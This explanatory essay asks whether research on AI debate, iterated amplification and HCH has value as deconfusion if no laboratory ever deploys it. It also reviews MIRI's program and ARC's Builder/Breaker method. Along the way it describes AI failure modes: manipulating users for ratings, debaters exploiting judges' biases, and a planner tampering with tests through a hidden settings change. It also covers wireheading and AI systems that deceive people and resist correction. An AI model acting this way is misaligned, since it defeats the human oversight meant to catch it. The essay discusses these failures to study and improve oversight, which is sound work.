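# Deconfusion as a justification for debate and amplification research that is never deployed

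## What debate, amplification and deconfusion are

Debate and iterated amplification are proposed ways of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI system, a new version learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them at a task.

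*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, nobody had documented a leading laboratory using such a method in production. Some researchers think the work is worthwhile anyway because it has made the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) less confusing. They call this kind of gain deconfusion.

### Why supervision gets hard

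Training a machine learning system requires a signal that separates good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. For some tasks a program can supply it, for example by applying the rules of Go to determine who won. For others a person can, by labeling a photograph or rating how well a car drives. For tasks like designing a transit system or setting economic policy, one person can neither do the job nor tell whether a system did it well, except perhaps by waiting several years for the results. Developers then tend to use a measurable proxy for what they want. If they train a system to maximize users' reported satisfaction, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

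In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell give several reasons why people fail to check answers correctly. A question about medical malpractice may require knowledge of both medicine and law, some questions take more computation than a person can do in their head, and people have biases. Irving and Askell add that a system trained on human judgments might have no standard for truth other than which answers people rate best, in which case a wrong answer that looks right earns as much reward as a right one.

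Sometimes a machine can do the checking instead. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the theorem but do not explain the proof. Mathematicians can therefore trust the result before any of them understands it. Questions like those about transit systems have no equivalent of Lean, so somebody still has to judge the answers.

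### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI debaters, Alice and Bob. Both receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing."

Their example is choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The original question involved climate, cost, flights and personal taste, but the judge ends up ruling on one small point about passports.

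The debate continues until one debater gives up, because the judge can feel sure before hearing everything relevant. The judge might feel sure of Bali after the opening answers, having forgotten about the passport, and sure of Alaska one move later, not knowing about the expedited service.

The exchange also leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice. Possible arguments, objections and replies form a tree, and one debate follows a single path down it. If Alice couldn't defend Alaska and switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path only because both debaters chose their moves to win. If there had been a better objection to Bali, a strong Alice would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals play one game. The amateur can't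 evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

The paper's clearest example of why the honest side should win involves counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when in fact there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are disputing a single number, and the judge can expose the lie by checking Alice's addition and testing whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the true count at the start, she could have defended it whichever halves Bob challenged. In theory, the same method lets a judge settle far more kinds of question than the judge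 could check alone, provided that Bob can always tell which half contains the error, a condition that later caused problems.

Arguments about ordinary questions, such as where to go on vacation, do not split so neatly. For these, debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting, and in 2018 they had only a toy test. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier named the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

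Irving and Askell suspect, on intuition alone, that debate helps only if the judge is good enough. A judge who can follow an argument, and who drops a bias once somebody exposes it, would reach better answers with debaters than without them. With a worse judge, the best way to win may be to play on the judge's biases, and debate would then make the answers worse.

Debate is proposed as a training method. Over many games, the model is rewarded for winning, and if honesty wins, it learns to open with honest answers. After training, users can be given the opening answer without a debate being run. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a single transcript is weak evidence, since the loser may have argued badly. People are too slow to judge every game, so a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and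 replace them most of the time.

### Amplification and HCH

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Paul Christiano's scheme, describes a person who works with a staff of AI copies. The person can get far more done in a day than they could alone, as a chief executive does with a large staff.

Barnes applies this scheme to the vacation question too. In the amplification step, the person splits it into smaller questions about which climates they like, what the flights cost and whether their passport is ready. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the results into an overall answer. Christiano and colleagues write this team of the person and the model copies as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the model. In the next step, which Cotra calls distillation, X trains on the team's questions and answers until it can produce such answers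 by itself in one go. The person then works with copies of the improved X, the new team does somewhat better than the old one, and X learns to imitate the new team.

At the start X answers at random and is no help, so it first learns to answer whatever a person can answer alone. Suppose that the person always consults two copies of X and that every imitation is perfect. After one round X does the work of one person. After two rounds it does the work of a person with two helpers, or three people. After three rounds it does the work of seven people, and after ten rounds 1,023. Real imitation would lose something each round, and whether the scheme would work depends heavily on how much.

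DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in a similar loop. A slow search found better moves than the network could find unaided, and the network learned to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determined who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside score. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits up questions and combines the answers.

So the scheme works only if hard thinking can be split into small pieces that people can do separately, a hypothesis that researchers call factored cognition. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, because they used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person. On these puzzles the model learned almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. It needed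 only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The result showed that the training loop can be stable, which was not obvious, since the model's training target changes as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues say the result sheds no light on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

If the rounds went on forever with no loss at any step, the result would be HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH." In HCH, a person answers a question and may put subquestions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on in an endless tree. Nobody could run this process, but researchers use it as one way to define exactly the vague phrase "what a person would say with much more time and help." They can then ask how close a trained system comes to HCH and, separately, whether HCH's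 answers would be any good. The hopeful view, as Barnes describes it, is that the answers will reflect what people want because the tree consists entirely of people trying to give a good answer. This is a claim about very large trees of people, which no one has ever observed.

Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification," and in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* Irving calls it a variant of Christiano's scheme for breaking up questions. According to Barnes, amplification trains a model to imitate the tree of questions and subquestions piece by piece, while in debate two models that already represent such a tree internally follow one branch down until they reach something a person can check.

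In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion and has no stake in the final result, whereas a debater answers to defend a case. Amplification, at least in its basic form, relies on a person to think of the right subquestions. In debate, an opponent does this instead and gains by finding the weak spot, which helps when a person would not know where to look. But debate also trains its models to be convincing. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds dangerous and say that their first attempts to remove the danger seemed to make the scheme worse.

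### Deconfusion

Nate Soares described deconfusion in a 2018 update on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. He defined it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense."

Soares's example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor supplied a better concept of size, in which two collections have the same size if you can match their members one to one. If you put eight new objects in front of the counting numbers, you can match the new objects with 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing remains unmatched, so adding eight leaves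 the size unchanged.

If you remove infinitely many numbers from the counting numbers, you may have none left, or eight, or infinitely many, depending on which ones you removed. "Infinity minus infinity" has no single value, so you can't subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞ to get 8 = 0. With Cantor's concept, we can answer half of the child's question and see that the other half never made sense.

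By the age of twenty, Soares had learned these concepts and was no longer confused. He did not need Cantor's talent to learn them, because someone else had already done the hard part and the result could be taught. Soares hoped the same would happen with AI. MIRI's research aimed to give later developers a clear view of the alignment problem, and its solutions did not have to be directly usable for building a safe system.

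Soares was writing about MIRI's own research, much of it mathematical, on questions such as how a system can reason about a world that contains it. Debate and amplification began as proposals for training real systems, so defending them as deconfusion needs a separate argument.

### The question

Suppose, then, that no laboratory ever trains a deployed model with debate or iterated amplification. What could the research still have been worth?

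Research of this kind can be useful in four ways, which its defenders do not always distinguish. It can produce a technique that someone uses, which is ruled out here because we suppose the research is never deployed. It can clarify a problem, so that people can state or settle something about supervising stronger systems that they previously got wrong or could not put into words. It can train researchers. By 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, Irving was chief scientist of the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, Christiano was head of safety at its American counterpart, and Dario Amodei, who wrote the debate paper with them, had co-founded Anthropic. They took whatever they learned from debate into those jobs, though they might have had much the same careers had they worked on something else. Finally, research can persuade the public or other scientists that a problem is real. Soares thinks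 persuasion depends on clarity, and argues that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after its advocates had clarified their own concepts. But a vivid demonstration can persuade people without making anyone less confused.

The only benefit at issue here is a clearer understanding of the alignment problem. Training researchers and raising public concern may be worthwhile, but neither shows that anyone understands alignment better.

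The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* draws the same distinction for impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing the world too drastically. It lists three practical uses before it comes to deconfusion. Even if nobody ever uses impact measures, the essay argues, drawing clear boundaries between "impact" and neighboring ideas could help people design powerful systems. The essay also raises a good objection by asking why this concept should come first. It would be cheating to claim that one line of work removes confusion and then, under pressure, to defend it by appealing to the value of research in general.

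The objection also applies to debate and amplification. Almost any serious research teaches somebody something, so the justification must be more specific. It must show that studying these two schemes has enabled people to say something correct about supervising systems that know more than they do, which they could not say before.

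## The case that becoming less confused is itself progress

Soares made the fullest argument for deconfusion in MIRI's 2018 update, where he had to explain why the institute worked on theories that no AI developer was using. His argument was roughly as follows.

1. The concepts people have today cannot state the alignment problem precisely.
2. Developers can build very powerful AI without any better concepts.
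3. Once somebody has made a concept clear, it passes easily to other people.
4. So researchers who clarify the concepts help whoever builds the systems, even if they build nothing themselves.

Soares offered his own thinking as evidence for the first premise. If someone pressed him to explain "optimization," or what it means to "aim" an AI system at a task, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. One of his examples starts with DeepMind's AlphaGo. It reasons only about a Go board, so it seems safe to say that it won't try to take over the world, however much computing power it runs on. Some alignment difficulties presumably begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require knowing the laws of physics, because ancient people reasoned perfectly well without knowing that there were any. Perhaps the system has to contain a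 small model of reality, but then somebody has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits is a model of reality and a chessboard is not. Soares couldn't, and he suspected that the question was itself confused. Anyone checking whether a new system reasons about the real world would therefore not know what to look for.

The second premise rests on a comparison with evolution, which produced human intelligence by keeping whatever worked, without any understanding of intelligence. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet the humans it produced like ice cream and use birth control. Developers mostly train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time toward better scores. Soares thinks they could reach powerful AI this way, also without understanding it, and find that its goals differ from the ones they trained it for. If powerful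 AI required good concepts, developers would have to develop them anyway, and nobody would need to argue for doing so separately.

He turned to physics for the third premise. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read the notes and put their content into a few equations, which other physicists could learn and build on. Archimedes could use parts of calculus about two thousand years before anyone could teach it as a method.

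Soares claims a similar history for AI risk. He writes that in 1998, serious people would say that a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged, or that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also see that it shouldn't. By 2018, he says, a fourteen-year-old could skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This example is weaker than Maxwell's because physicists who doubted his equations could calculate with them and check the answers, whereas arguments about AI have not ended the dispute in the same way. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) notes that the psychologist Steven Pinker was still arguing in 2018 that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would understand the nuances of its instructions.

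The conclusion needs two assumptions beyond the three premises. The first is that developers need precise concepts to make powerful systems safe. Soares argues that the greater the forces people use, the more precisely they have to aim them. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compared the situation to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had invented calculus or Newtonian mechanics. The second assumption is that the clear concepts will arrive before the powerful systems do. Soares was aware of this deadline, but he also thought that some confusions cannot clear up until others have. If he is right, extra researchers can speed up the work only so far.

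### What a result looks like

Soares's favorite example of a success is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that MIRI researchers published in 2016. Mathematicians often call an unproved theorem "probably true," and sensibly so. Similarly, a person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for these judgments, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including whether the theorem follows from the axioms and what the digit is.

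Logical induction gives an account of what makes such probabilities reasonable. It treats them as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The prices are reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The published algorithm meets this standard but is far too slow for practical use.

Soares wrote that "the theories themselves aren't the interesting novelty." He was excited that somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He regretted that no AI journal or conference would take a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y." If debate research is worth doing for the sake of deconfusion, its defenders should be able to fill in X and Y. Soares concedes, though,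 that Y tends to sound obvious afterward and that the evidence for this kind of progress is mostly abstract argument.

Soares uses interval arithmetic to illustrate how a result of this kind may be useful without making AI any more capable. Computers store many numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, the square-root operation returns 1.97 and 2.03, and the true root must lie between them. The user gains a guarantee about how wrong the answer can be, but the calculation doesn't get any faster. Insights about alignment might be similar, in which case researchers should spread them as widely as possible.

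Insights from deconfusion might also be like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats on its own but was central to how people discovered machine learning. A clear theory of optimization could likewise help developers build more powerful systems, whether or not those systems are safe. MIRI could not tell in advance which sort of insight it would find, so in 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private.

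This policy is hard to reconcile with the third premise, since a concept can't pass to people who never hear of it. Soares replied that early results are like Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell came along. That reply is fair up to a point, though he admitted that secrecy would deprive MIRI of useful outside criticism. The debate and amplification papers were published, so other researchers could look for flaws in them.

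### How much the argument claims

Supporters and critics of MIRI's research often disagreed about what it was supposed to achieve. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had criticized the work, said he had more than once found that his objection missed what the researchers actually believed. Rice and Manheim tried to clarify the purpose of what MIRI called highly reliable agent designs, its program of mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. They found four different arguments for the program.

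The most modest claim, called incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for example, argued that studying decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail. This leaves open whether other research would help more. The claim is also disputable, because a better theory of decisions might also speed up the development of dangerous AI, which Dai had earlier given as a reason to stop such work.

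The deconfusion argument, as Rice and Manheim state it, is much bolder. The claim is that clearing up confusion about minds and agency will help with alignment, and that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI otherwise. The research need not produce a precise theory, as long as it leaves people much less confused. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, doubted that there was one true theory of rationality to discover, but thought safety work "fairly hopeless while still so radically confused" about what words like "rationality" describe.

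Precise specification adds a demand for exactness. Here the goal is a theory of rationality so precise that people could build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Prediction asks for still more, a theory that could take any agent at all, including one made by methods that nobody understands, and say roughly how it will act. Rice and Manheim put the difference in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how an advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system:

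∃x P(x)

Prediction needs a theory that makes it true for every system:

∀x P(x)

Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, though the independent researcher John Wentworth was working toward it. Wentworth compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle work out how a gas behaves from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice they can predict little of interest without the simpler theory of statistical mechanics. Vanessa Kosoy objected that analyzing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable, and that such a theory would therefore need at least some limits on the agent's design. She was commenting on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), a blog post by Rice that was an earlier version of the paper.

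Critics also doubted the more modest goal of precise specification. Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, which would leave no elegant theory to find. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that researchers already had some very precise theories, such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. These theories didn't seem to have helped with real AI systems.

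There is a weak claim, that this research helps somewhat, and a strong one, that alignment is hopeless without it. The weak claim is easier to defend, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to support ten researchers or a thousand. The strong claim could guide that decision, but defending it requires showing that nothing else will work. Rice and Manheim make this requirement explicit in a logical formula for when MIRI's agenda deserves priority. One of the formula's conditions is that approaches based on today's machine learning are unlikely to succeed.

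Iterated amplification is one of those approaches, so the strong claim for MIRI's research requires arguing that amplification probably won't be enough. Rice's post explains, as he understood it, that amplification is another way to gain clarity about alignment but does not break thinking down far enough. Presumably this is because each person in the tree still thinks in ways that no one has explained. Ngo disagreed, arguing that work on machine learning safety also removes confusion and might be the better way to do it.

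Defenders of debate and amplification research need the first half of the deconfusion argument, that clearing up confusion helps, but not the claim that there is no hope otherwise. They can think that studying HCH taught people something even if they don't believe alignment is impossible without it. The research does have to be more than incidentally useful, since almost any research is useful in that way. If its defenders also want it to have priority over other work, they have to show that the other work would have cleared up less confusion.

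If no laboratory ever uses these schemes, the options narrow further. A theory that explains how to build one safe system is directly useful only if somebody builds that system, so a proof that debate works for models trained by debate would have no direct use. Any benefit would have to come from lessons that also hold for systems trained in other ways. Those lessons need not predict how every possible agent will behave, but a single example that works on paper would not be enough.

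### Clarity for a purpose

Soares wrote about deconfusion as if it belonged to fundamental theory. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who came from the theory of distributed computing, thought this was too narrow. Shimi proposed that deconfusing an idea means explaining it in terms of ideas that people understand better, always with some application in mind.

The condition is easy to meet, because Shimi counts almost anything as an application, including plain curiosity. The application determines which version of an idea is good enough. A few well-chosen examples of AI going wrong may be enough for a newcomer to grasp the risk, but no help to someone who has to write a program that detects it. There is no point in looking for the essence of the idea apart from any use. Shimi even credits a cooking teacher with deconfusion for explaining what different techniques do to food, an explanation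 that was still useful years later.

Shimi also describes what confusion looks like from outside. People contradict themselves, change what they mean by a word when challenged without noticing, and argue for hours without finding where they disagree. A student who hasn't read the textbook yet is not confused in this sense, so most teaching doesn't count as deconfusion.

Shimi names three kinds of tool for clearing up confusion. One is the *handle*, an explanation that lets people grasp a single idea. It can be a formal definition, a list of examples, or even a story. Shimi's example from alignment is HCH, which Christiano used to pin down the idea of a person's enlightened judgment.

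Sometimes several explanations get stuck because they lack the same concepts. Researchers then need a *language*, a new set of basic terms for explaining many things. Shimi compares this to programmers finding that their available functions divide the problem in the wrong places. The example from AI safety is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which made inner alignment a separate part of the problem. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal it was rewarded for.

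A *translation* restates a question in the terms of a field that already has clear concepts for it. Shimi knew of no example in alignment, but debate seems a fair candidate. Irving and colleagues started with a vague question about how a weak judge could learn the truth from much stronger advisers, and restated it in terms of computational complexity theory. Mathematicians in that field had spent decades studying what a limited checker can verify with the help of a powerful prover. The prime-counting game is a small result of this translation.

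Translating a question into formal terms may change it. The checker in a theorem, for example, doesn't tire or have favorites as human judges do. Shimi similarly says that anyone can write a formal definition with a little practice, and that the hard part is to argue that it captures the idea people were confused about. Shimi also lists universality as a concept that still badly needed clarifying, though much of Christiano's work depends on it. Universality is roughly the condition that a supervisor knows everything the supervised model knows.

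The amendment suits debate and amplification fairly well, since both began with a definite use, and Shimi thinks having a use in mind also makes deconfusion easier to check. But if nobody trains a model with either scheme, that use is gone, and the clarified ideas would have to serve another, such as judging whether a different way of supervising a model is likely to work.

### What became of MIRI's program

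MIRI put the argument into practice and reported the results in later updates. In 2018 it had two main lines of research. The older one, Agent Foundations, had produced logical induction and was largely public. The newer one, begun in 2017, sought entirely new foundations for optimization, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could see what a system was doing and aim it. The staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, and kept the technical details private. Soares wrote that none of them expected this research to end soon.

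By December 2020 he had given up on the project as a main effort. It had "largely failed," he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive.

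MIRI also continued other conceptual work. Scott Garrabrant published a new way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Kosoy worked on how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be false. MIRI was also studying debate and amplification theoretically. Evan Hubinger, who spent much of the year on them, proposed two variants of debate and compared alignment schemes by the computational difficulty of the problems they could in theory solve.

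The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. In its June newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes." In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, who lost his job when MIRI dropped the team, described the decision as part of a change of strategy. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster."

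Since then the institute has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public to halt the race to superintelligence. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research. It planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, which by then was largely governance work. In its current account of its own history, MIRI writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency."

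This history counts most against the assumption about timing. An organization with committed staff and several million dollars a year made deconfusion its main work, and its leaders concluded that the clarity would not come soon enough. They may be wrong about how much time remains, but they were the people most inclined to believe in the approach.

The line of research that Soares declared a failure was an attempt to find new foundations for building AI, which is closer to precise specification than to deconfusion alone. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that clarifying concepts is useless, and it does not show that people learned nothing along the way. Still, counting the project as a success at deconfusion would be too generous. Soares said in 2018 that deconfusion was what generally excited MIRI's researchers about a result, but they kept the details private, so outsiders cannot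 tell what became clearer.

Agent Foundations has a better claim to have reduced confusion. In an online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is an insider's opinion about how researchers talk. It does not show that any developer built a safer system because of those ideas, which is the outcome Soares promises in the fourth step of his argument.

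MIRI's turn to politics also makes sense given the strong claim. Anyone who believes that alignment is hopeless without deep clarity, and that this clarity won't come in time, has good reason to want AI development stopped. The weak claim doesn't lead to that conclusion, because partial clarity can still be worth having.

Debate and amplification researchers work under the same deadline, and in 2020 MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals as well as their own. But debate and amplification research starts much closer to the systems that laboratories are building, because it assumes that models will be trained by gradient descent, which MIRI wanted to replace. If studying debate reveals a way to fool a human judge, a company that trains its models on human judgments could use that finding without waiting for a new theory of optimization.

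## The case for studying schemes one expects to fail

Some researchers think debate and amplification are worth studying even though they doubt that either would work on very capable systems. They argue that anyone who tries to write out a complete proposal soon discovers what it depends on. For example, someone who starts from the reasonable-sounding idea that AI systems could check one another has to explain why the checker would report what it finds.

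Soares believed that most alignment research avoided the hard part of the problem, which he called the sharp left turn. In a sharp left turn, an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, but its good behavior does not. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, replied that this idea had not yet been tested much against evidence or formal reasoning, and was too vague to guide research. ARC preferred to describe particular ways an AI might become more capable, such as following longer chains of logical deduction, and then ask whether a proposed safety method would still work.

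Another participant objected that describing a vague difficulty precisely may be the hard part, so people who work only on problems they can already describe will miss it. The ARC researcher answered that a problem can be concrete without being formal, as long as someone can give examples of the difficulty and point to where a given proposal would fail because of it. The researcher would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously if it had explained a pattern of failures, but existing proposals failed for much more basic reasons. The objector recommended comparing similar failures across many strategies to find what they have in common, which also requires proposals specific enough to fail.

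### Proposing and breaking

In 2021, Christiano described how he worked. He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ideas for preventing it depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow, so he was looking for a training method that would work however those facts turned out.

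So he alternates between thinking of a method that might work and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails. The story can be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. He also rejects methods that are safe but uncompetitive, meaning they give up too much of what an unsafe system could do.

This standard is strict, but it speeds up the research because finding one way for an algorithm to fail is usually easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. Computer scientists similarly look for a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. But nobody can write out a whole world as they can a graph, so whether a failure story is plausible remains a matter of judgment. Christiano admits this, and points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and arrived at exact definitions later.

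As Christiano fills in the details of a failure story, he may find that it contradicts itself, in which case he keeps the method. If the story is consistent, he tries to repair the method. If he can't, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out. If every method he can think of fails, he tries to combine the stories into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second kind of success.

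He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If he failed, he expected to have found a few simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems unavoidable. Other researchers could try their own methods on those situations, even if they had no interest in his.

### One round on amplification

ARC later presented this method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. A short round on amplification, using Christiano's examples, might begin with a company that wants an AI to design a computing cluster.

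Builder suggests that the AI predict what the company's cameras and speed tests would show under each plan, and that people approve the plans with the best predicted results. Breaker answers that the AI might find a plan that tampers with the tests through a settings change that no human reviewer would recognize as a security hole. That plan's predicted results would then look better than those of any honest plan.

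Builder now adds amplification, so that copies of the AI can help the reviewer with smaller questions, such as what each change of settings does.

Breaker asks how the AI learned so much about computers. Gradient descent searched through an enormous number of possible models of the world and found one that predicted the training data well. That search was far bigger than anything the AI can do while answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to store in the finished network, so the reviewer and the copies can't retrace it in small steps. The AI's model may well represent what code is running on a machine that no camera can see, but no chain of small questions leads from what the reviewer understands to that fact. The company loses to competitors who use their models if it refuses to use its own, but if it does use it, the reviewer is again approving plans without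 seeing their hidden effects.

Breaker has found an assumption that the original proposal did not state. For amplification to work here, factored cognition must hold for learning as well as for questions, because an AI may know something only as the result of a search that nobody could split into smaller parts.

Builder can try again with imitative generalization. Developers search only among models that a person can understand with help, instead of letting gradient descent choose any model that predicts the data. They choose one that the person finds plausible and can use to make the same predictions. The person can then consult the model to find out whether a plan tampers with the tests. Breaker imagines a model written entirely in terms of atoms, which are enough to predict the data. Facts about which atoms make up a camera or a computer would complicate the model without improving its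 predictions, so the search would tend to leave them out, even though the person needs them.

Christiano found this last story impossible as told, because no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. But he kept the objection, because a coarser model would cause the same trouble if its concepts were strange enough to people. He had still not solved the underlying problem, which is that a model may contain information its supervisors need and they may have no way to extract it. ARC later studied this problem directly, calling it eliciting latent knowledge.

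Nobody observed any of this in a real system, and Christiano concedes that real networks won't learn anything so tidy. He doubts this matters much, since a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking probably won't succeed on complicated ones. That seems reasonable, but the round shows only that amplification needs an assumption about learning, not how often that assumption would be false in practice.

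Asking for specific mechanisms can also help two people find out where they disagree. In a December 2022 discussion published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, Gabriel Alfour, who worked there, told Christiano that AI supervisors would fail to judge the complex and dangerous plans of the AI they supervised. Christiano asked what would let the planner, but not the supervisor, cope with such unfamiliar plans. Alfour's answers showed that he had misunderstood Christiano's scheme, in which the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and see the same data. Christiano's own worry was the narrower one that the planning part might understand something that the supervising part does not use in its answers.

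Once that was settled, Alfour's main objection turned out to be different. He feared that even a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system of many models and their tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that the usual technical methods don't address this. Clearing up Alfour's misreading was ordinary explanation and hardly counts as deconfusion. But Shimi's sign of confusion was that people argue for hours without finding where they disagree. Alfour and Christiano did find where they disagreed, and a scheme that neither was proposing to build that day helped them do so.

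### The game as a way to choose concepts

Demski connected this method to MIRI's kind of research in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He prefers to think of the game as cooperative. Builder and Breaker both want a plan that works, with Builder guarding against dismissing good plans and Breaker against accepting bad ones.

Builder tries to give an argument for safety that states its assumptions openly and makes as few as possible, since each is another way for the plan to fail. Breaker can attack the argument with a counterexample that makes one of the assumptions hard to believe, or with a case in which every stated assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. The second kind of case shows that the argument is incomplete, and Builder has to reason more carefully or admit to another assumption. Breaker uncovered the assumption about learning this way in the round on amplification.

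According to Demski, people who play the game for long find that words such as "optimization," "agent" and "values" keep coming up, and that their confusion about those words is holding them back. That partly answers the question, raised earlier about impact measures, of why researchers should clarify one concept before another. They can start with the concepts that keep getting in the way of actual plans. Demski thinks Christiano and MIRI both want a clear statement of the problem, but that Christiano tries to reach it by repeatedly attempting partial solutions.

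The game can also help readers distinguish objections from predictions. Demski says newcomers to the alignment literature would be mistaking Breaker's objections for predictions if they concluded that researchers are confident in wireheading, where AI systems trained by reward seize control of the reward signal. The same feedback can fit both a system that wants what people want and one that wants good feedback, so feedback alone can't rule out wireheading. It would be about as bad for a plan to rely on wireheading happening as to rely on it not happening.

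Demski thinks that when Breaker feels sure a whole plan is doomed but can find only minor technical faults, those faults are still worth pointing out. If Breaker's feeling is wrong, Builder has something useful to fix. If it is right, Breaker can still eliminate one version of the plan after another, which Demski calls "a fine type of progress, even if slow." Slow progress is less comforting to anyone who shares MIRI's view of how much time is left.

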